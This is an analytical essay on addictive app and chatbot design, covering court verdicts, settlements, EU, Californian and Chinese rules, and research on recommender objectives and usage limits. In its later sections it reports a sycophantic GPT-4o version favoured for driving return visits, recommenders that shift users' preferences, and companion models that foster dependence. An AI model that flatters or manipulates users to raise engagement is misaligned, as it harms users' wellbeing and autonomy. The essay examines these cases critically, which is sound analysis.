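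The Amish of North America, who restrict phones and television, show how a culture can spread from parents to children, as genes do. They have about six children per family, and most of those children stay in the church. With six children per couple, a group can avoid shrinking even if only a third of them stay. But the Amish had large families long before smartphones, so their growth doesn't show that avoiding technology raises birth rates.

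Selection also works only if a product reduces the number of children people have or raise, so it would do little against one that began to affect people at 60 or made them less ambitious but equally fertile. It also wouldn't necessarily favour the hard-working, self-controlled parents that Miller expects. The births that the iPhone seems to have prevented were largely unintended, so people who don't plan their families might leave more descendants than those who do.

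### Does variety protect a society?

A society might not need to wait for evolution to protect it if its people already differ enough. Turchin and Denkenberger note that several small epidemics can add up to a disaster, but they think having many artificial pleasures gives some protection. Someone who moves between many pleasures lives something like an ordinary life, and most people would prefer that to pressing one button. Brains also vary in how prone they are to addiction, so any single product is unlikely to addict everyone.

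Having varied pleasures protects people well against fixating on one, like a rat pressing a lever, but not against losing too much time to all of them. Suppose a man uses six apps for 20 minutes each a day. He isn't addicted to any of them, but together they take up two hours, and because they differ he never tires of them all at once. If he were choosing between football, cooking for friends and one of the apps each evening, the competition between those pleasures would do more to keep him fit and in company.

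Differences between people make extinction much less likely, but they don't prevent decline. Suppose 60 of every 100 people work, so each worker supports 1.67 people, including themselves. If a third of the workers drop out, the remaining 40 must each support 2.5 people, or 50% more. Automation could make up the difference, but Turchin and Denkenberger expect automation and a basic income to leave many people with little to do, which they expect to increase demand for easy stimulation.

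Resistant people may also need one another. A teenager who doesn't care for her phone is still alone on Saturday if all her friends are on theirs, and she may pick it up just to talk to them. Thirty such teenagers would have a much better chance of keeping their way of life at one school than scattered across thirty schools.

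## Laws and designs for products that are not broken

A law can change how every teenager in a country uses an app, all at once, which no teenager could do alone. But ordinary safety practice starts by looking for a fault. Engineers write a specification, test the product against it and repair whatever fails, and the video app described earlier would pass those tests.

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks a product against its specification, from *validation*, which checks that it does what people need. Validation could catch the user's lost sleep, but only if somebody thought to check sleep. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has developed a method that makes such a check more likely. A team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, then works out how the system could cause them even when every component works. For the video app, one loss might be "users sleep less than they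 meant to". However, the company usually writes the list, and it may prefer to leave out a loss to users that it profits from.

### Defects of manufacture and of design

Courts have long dealt with products that hurt people even though they were made as intended. In American law, a product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, like a lemonade bottle that explodes because the glass is cracked. It has a *design defect* if it was made as intended but the design is too dangerous. The standard example is the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire when the car was hit from behind. Ford had chosen the tank's position, so checking a Pinto against its blueprints would not have revealed the problem.

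The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. In an invented example, autoplay gives an app's users convenience worth $2 million a year and does them $5 million of harm. If the app asked before starting each video, users would keep half the convenience and suffer $1 million of harm, leaving them $3 million better off than with autoplay. The company would object that it would sell fewer advertisements. Courts normally count the cost of a safer design, such as the price of a stronger fuel tank, but it is less clear that they should count revenue that depends on the harm.

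A company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, but a plaintiff claiming *negligence* must show that it did not. In 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, the Los Angeles judge in charge of thousands of claims against social media companies, ruled that the law on defective products did not fit these services, but she let the negligence claims continue. The jury in the first trial therefore considered how carefully the companies had designed their platforms, not whether the platforms were legally defective products.

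### The Los Angeles case

The plaintiff, Kaley G.M., a 20-year-old from Chico, California, had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. She sued in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026), her lawyers argued that infinite scroll, autoplay and beauty filters hooked young users. She said using the platforms had led to depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

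Her lawyers focused on these features partly because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online companies from liability for what other people post. The companies built autoplay themselves, so a claim about it has a better chance of surviving a Section 230 defense.

*Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy) describes internal documents showing that Meta allowed beauty filters even though employees and 18 experts had raised concerns about harm. Kaley testified that she still felt compelled to sneak out of work to scroll. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said social media use could be "problematic" but not "clinically addictive". Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, said that his children used YouTube for hours each day and that he thought it was good for them.

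The companies also disputed causation. Meta blamed Kaley's difficult childhood for her mental health problems. YouTube pointed to account records showing that she used it only briefly each day, and her lawyer replied that she often watched without logging in. After the verdict, Meta said that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

On 25 March 2026, after more than eight days of deliberation, the jury found that both companies had designed their platforms negligently, known that the designs were dangerous, failed to warn of the risks, and caused Kaley substantial harm. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, which makes Meta's share of the total $4.2 million and YouTube's $1.8 million. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, or $4.2 million roughly every 11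 minutes.

On 9 June, Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. Her 26-page ruling found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", and made a similar finding about YouTube, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. A press release from Kaley's lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), quotes a further finding that Meta had shown "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and YouTube followed within a week, according to WTOP News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict that faulted them for* (2026).

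### What one verdict establishes

The verdict shows that an American jury can hold a company responsible for a product that worked as designed. The finding that the companies knew of the danger also places the harm well above "accident" on the legal scale described earlier.

The verdict is much weaker evidence of how often these platforms harm people. A California civil jury needs only to find a claim more likely true than not, and only nine of the twelve jurors must agree. The companies' conduct had to be a *substantial factor* in the harm, which means more than a trivial one but not necessarily the only or main cause. Kaley's childhood and Instagram's design could both have been substantial factors, so the jury could be right even though the causes are complex, as Meta says. The finding about one heavy user is also consistent with the small average benefits of quitting social media.

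A jury's verdict does not bind later juries, and an appeal court could still overturn this one. No second jury in the Los Angeles cases had reached a verdict by November. Novak Jones (2026), in *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused*, reports that the next two teenagers whose cases were due for trial settled or dropped their claims. Jury selection for another trial began in October, but Meta and then Snap settled with both plaintiffs. Settlements pay plaintiffs sooner, but no jury then examines the evidence on causation in those cases. The next test trials are due in March 2027.

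The companies face more than 3,000 other personal injury cases, according to The Straits Times' *Why social media giants are on trial in the US for hooking*. If every plaintiff won $6 million, the total would exceed $18 billion.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to that sum to settle with nearly every American state, without admitting wrongdoing. Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?* describes the terms for users under 18:

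- a combined limit of two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, which parents can extend and which excludes direct messages
- a default block on feeds and videos from midnight to 6 am
- a pause after 15 minutes of continuous use, with reminders at 60 and 90 minutes
- hidden counts of likes, and no notifications for most purposes at night or in school hours

Meta can keep its personalised recommendations, and teenagers must choose to switch to a chronological feed or turn off autoplay. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who testified for the states, objects in The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026) that teenagers who reach the limit may be distressed because the design leaves them craving more. His objection fits the distinction between use and wanting, since a lock reduces use without necessarily reducing wanting.

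The settlement still needed a judge's approval when the parties announced it. Unusually, about $5.3 billion of the payment depends on whether other major platforms adopt similar protections and meet payment conditions. This provision addresses competition between platforms, since a limit on one company may do little for a teenager's sleep if she can open TikTok when Instagram locks her out at ten in the evening.

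### Three ways to regulate

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to avoid "systemic risks", including harm to mental health and disrupted sleep, but it does not directly ban addictive design, as IET's *EU accuses TikTok of addictive design that may breach digital rules* explains. Platforms must assess the risks they create and take effective, proportionate measures against them.

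On 6 February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act, preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and recommender system breached the Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and changing the recommender system. In July it reached similar findings about Instagram and Facebook, and asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default.

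The Commission went further in November by objecting to the data TikTok's recommender learns from. If someone watches a video about weight loss to the end, the software becomes more likely to show her others like it, and the "not interested" button may not be enough to stop it. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed or* (2026) lists the Commission's suggested remedies, which would change what the recommender optimizes for as well as the features around it. They include relying more on what users say they want and no longer using viewing time to choose videos.

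TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" and said the November findings misrepresented how the platform works. In late November the Commission had still not fined TikTok, although it had opened the case in February 2024, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios hacia* (2026). TikTok can examine the file, reply in writing and offer changes before any final decision. The largest possible fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the*, reports that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, had hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

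The Commission may struggle to defend such demands in court. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis for the Commission's findings against Meta contestable. Because the Act does not ban any specific feature, the Commission has to show that a company's safeguards are inadequate and that the changes the Commission wants are proportionate.

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and mainly requires warnings and safeguards. An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and, at least every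 three hours of continuing use, remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Users injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The final law addresses many of the safeguard failures alleged in the suicide cases, but it still lets companies tune companion chatbots for longer conversations.

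China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, make the service easy to exit, watch for signs of dependence and intervene when they found them. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

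| | European Union | California | China (December 2025 draft) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the rules regulate | How large platforms assess and reduce the risks of their designs | Disclosure, suicide protocols and protection of minors | Design goals, and the response to users' dependence |
| Breaks | No interval in the Act, but the Commission asks for effective breaks | A reminder every three hours for known minors | A reminder after two hours for all users |
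| Main weakness | Slow, and each demand open to challenge | No limit on engagement optimisation | A provider can deny having a forbidden goal, and must monitor users' emotions closely |

The monitoring required by the Chinese approach is a serious drawback. To detect that a user is becoming dependent, a company has to analyse her most private conversations, and it could use the same analysis to keep her talking.

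### Changing what the software aims for

A company that wanted to stop maximising the time people spend on its product would need another measure to maximise, such as how people rate an item afterwards. Goodrow described such a measure, *valued watchtime*, in a 2021 post on YouTube's blog. YouTube surveys some viewers, counts a video as valuable if they give it four or five stars, and trains software to predict how everyone else would have rated it.

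Suppose the recommender from the earlier example can offer a series that the user would watch for 50 minutes, with a 20% chance that she would rate it highly, or a cooking video that she would watch for 12 minutes, with a 90% chance. The series ranks higher by minutes watched, but the cooking video ranks higher by expected valued minutes, with 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 compared with 50 × 0.2 = 10 for the series.

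It wins narrowly because the measure still multiplies by time. A 60-minute series with the same ratings would beat it. Ratings also depend on when the company asks, since a viewer may give a programme five stars at midnight and regret it the next morning. Few people answer surveys, and some may praise documentaries they don't enjoy. YouTube was using satisfaction surveys years before the Los Angeles jury found its design negligent, so adopting a better measure does not determine how much it influences the product.

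Milli and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They compared the posts Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for users with the posts those users said they wanted to see. The algorithm favoured angry political posts that made users feel worse about their opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking by stated preferences reduced the anger, but there were signs that it would also show users more posts from their own political side.

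Another option is to penalise software for changing what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a method in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*:

1. Train a model on records of past use to predict how people's preferences change in response to what they see.
2. Before releasing a new recommender, use the model to simulate how users' preferences would develop under it.
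3. Choose a baseline of "safe" shifts, such as how preferences would develop without the system's interference.
4. Train the recommender on engagement minus a penalty for moving users away from the baseline.

In simplified form, the score is

score = expected engagement − λ × distance from the baseline

where λ sets how much a shift costs. Suppose one plan would produce 675 minutes of use in a month and move a user 0.6 units from the baseline, while another would produce 300 minutes and move her 0.1. If λ is 500, the first plan wins by 375 to 250. If λ is 1,000, the second wins by 200 to 75. The switch comes at λ = 750, and no experiment can tell a company which side of that number to choose.

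In simulations, recommenders trained for long-term engagement moved users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Those trained with the penalty avoided this and still produced engagement. The users were simulated, so we don't know how well the method would predict real people. The penalty also treats all departures from the baseline alike. It would count against both a chess course that gave someone a new passion and a game that made her lose interest in her friends. The later paper by Carroll and colleagues, on changing reward functions, found similar problems with every aim it compared.

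*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes scoring a system as if the user's preferences had developed without its influence. If a recommender turned a user into a conspiracy theorist, the user's new tastes would not raise its score, so it would have no incentive to convert him. It might still do so by accident, because the method removes the incentive to change people without adding one to leave them alone.

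### Adding places to stop

Stopping points are easier to build because they don't require changes to the recommender. They restore the pauses that casinos and feeds removed, and how well they work depends heavily on the details. NPR reported in 2024 that in TikTok's own tests, a prompt after 60 minutes reduced teenagers' average use only from 108.5 to about 107 minutes a day. The figures came from internal documents that faulty redactions had left readable in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky.

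Making people pause before an app opens seems to reduce how often they use it. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, studied 280 people who had installed an app that made them wait briefly before opening certain other apps, then asked whether they still wanted to continue. They decided not to 36% of the time. By the sixth week, they also tried to open those apps 37% less often than in the first. Together, these effects would cut openings by more than half. But these people had installed one sec because they wanted to cut back, and the main analysis had no control group. Teenagers may simply tap through the same pause if a court orders it.

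The difference in timing may also matter. Someone reaching for her phone has not started watching anything yet, while a prompt after an hour competes with a video that software selected to keep her watching.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they optimise for

In an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI said that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It said it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. It introduced reminders to take a break in long sessions. In January 2026, when it announced plans to test advertising, it repeated that it does not optimise for time spent.

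Return visits are also a measure of engagement, and people return to slot machines as well as to good dictionaries. A company can truthfully say that it does not maximise minutes and still choose a model because it brings people back. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had to withdraw that spring, had done well in an A/B test because users were more likely to return. It also reported that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October to aim for 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

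Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, says that Claude should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. It compares good engagement to that of a friend we visit because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled. This is close to the standard of considered judgement, but it sets a goal for the model's behaviour and does not cover the measures managers use to decide what to release.

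Independent researchers have tested the models' replies. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark from the AI company Hugging Face, gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers messages based on online posts by users of AI companions. All the models encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries. *HumaneAgencyBench* (2025), by Sturgeon and colleagues, measured how well models support people's control over their own lives, for example by encouraging learning and not manipulating people's values. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at not manipulating values.

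Both benchmarks used language models to judge replies in short exchanges. A model could do well on them and still make people dependent over six months. Neither benchmark can show what a company rewards in training or which version its managers prefer after an A/B test. An outside auditor would need the company's records of those decisions, and data on what happens to users as well as how often they return.

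### Do restrictions work?

The largest natural experiment began in November 2019, when China limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days and three hours on public holidays, with none between 10 pm and 8 am. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of these limits in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, using records of more than seven billion hours of play. After the limits began, accounts were 1.14 times more likely to show heavy play in any given week, defined as more than four hours a day on at least six days.

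The records did not include players' ages, so the study could not isolate minors. If a fifth of heavy players were minors and half of them complied, heavy play would fall by 10%, but a 12.5% rise among adults would offset that completely. One advantage of not separating players by age is that the data would still include children who borrowed a parent's account, whom figures for accounts registered to minors would miss.

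The much stricter rule of 2021 allows minors one hour of online gaming, from 8 to 9 pm, on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors' share of the time spent on its domestic games fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later. Tencent also used facial recognition to catch children on adult accounts. But its figures cover only players it had identified as minors, so we can't tell how many others were playing undetected. Zendle and colleagues studied the earlier rule, so their results don't show that the later one failed.

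From 2011, South Korea barred children under 16 from many online games between midnight and 6 am, a block similar to the one Meta has accepted. *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight* (Lee, Kim and Hong, 2017) estimated that the rule added about a minute and a half to children's sleep. Children could get around it by using a parent's identity or switching to mobile games, which it did not cover. The government abolished the rule after a decade.

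Restrictions are harder to evade when the product is a large machine in a shop. Norway removed its slot machines in 2007 and later introduced new ones with loss limits and compulsory breaks. Lund (2009) surveyed people who had played the old machines and found that they gambled less often and reported fewer problems after the ban, with little sign that they had moved to other forms of gambling. A phone offers far more substitutes. When Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Instagram users a chronological feed in an experiment on the 2020 American election, the users spent less time on Instagram but more on TikTok and YouTube.

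### Paternalism and lost benefits

Opponents also object that the state should not tell people when to stop watching. This objection is stronger against limits on adults than against limits on children, whose parents and schools already restrict them. It is also stronger against a lock than against a pause. Camerer and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, recommend rules that greatly help people who are making mistakes and burden everyone else very little. Suppose 1,000 people see a five-second pause, 200 of them would rather have stopped already, and 50 of those 200 now stop, each saving 20 minutes. Together they save 1,000 minutes, while the pause takes about 83 minutes in total from the whole group. A lock could deprive the other 800 people of hours of watching that they had good reason to want.

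Adults' choices give mixed evidence about whether they want help limiting their use of these products. Most participants in the phone experiment set limits voluntarily, which suggests that many do. But European law entitles TikTok's users to a feed without personalisation, and Infobae reports that only 0.2% use it. Perhaps nearly everyone prefers the personalised feed, or perhaps most people have never found the setting or would switch only if their friends did. A regulator could learn more by changing the default for a random group of users and seeing how many change it back.

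A product that harms some people may also help others, and restrictions can hurt those who have come to depend on it. In February 2023 Replika abruptly stopped its companions from engaging in erotic roleplay. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) reports that many users felt their companion had become someone else and described something like mourning. A regulator who orders a company to make its companion colder overnight could cause the distress that the order was meant to prevent. Warning users, changing the product gradually and offering human support would reduce that risk, but would leave the design in place for longer.
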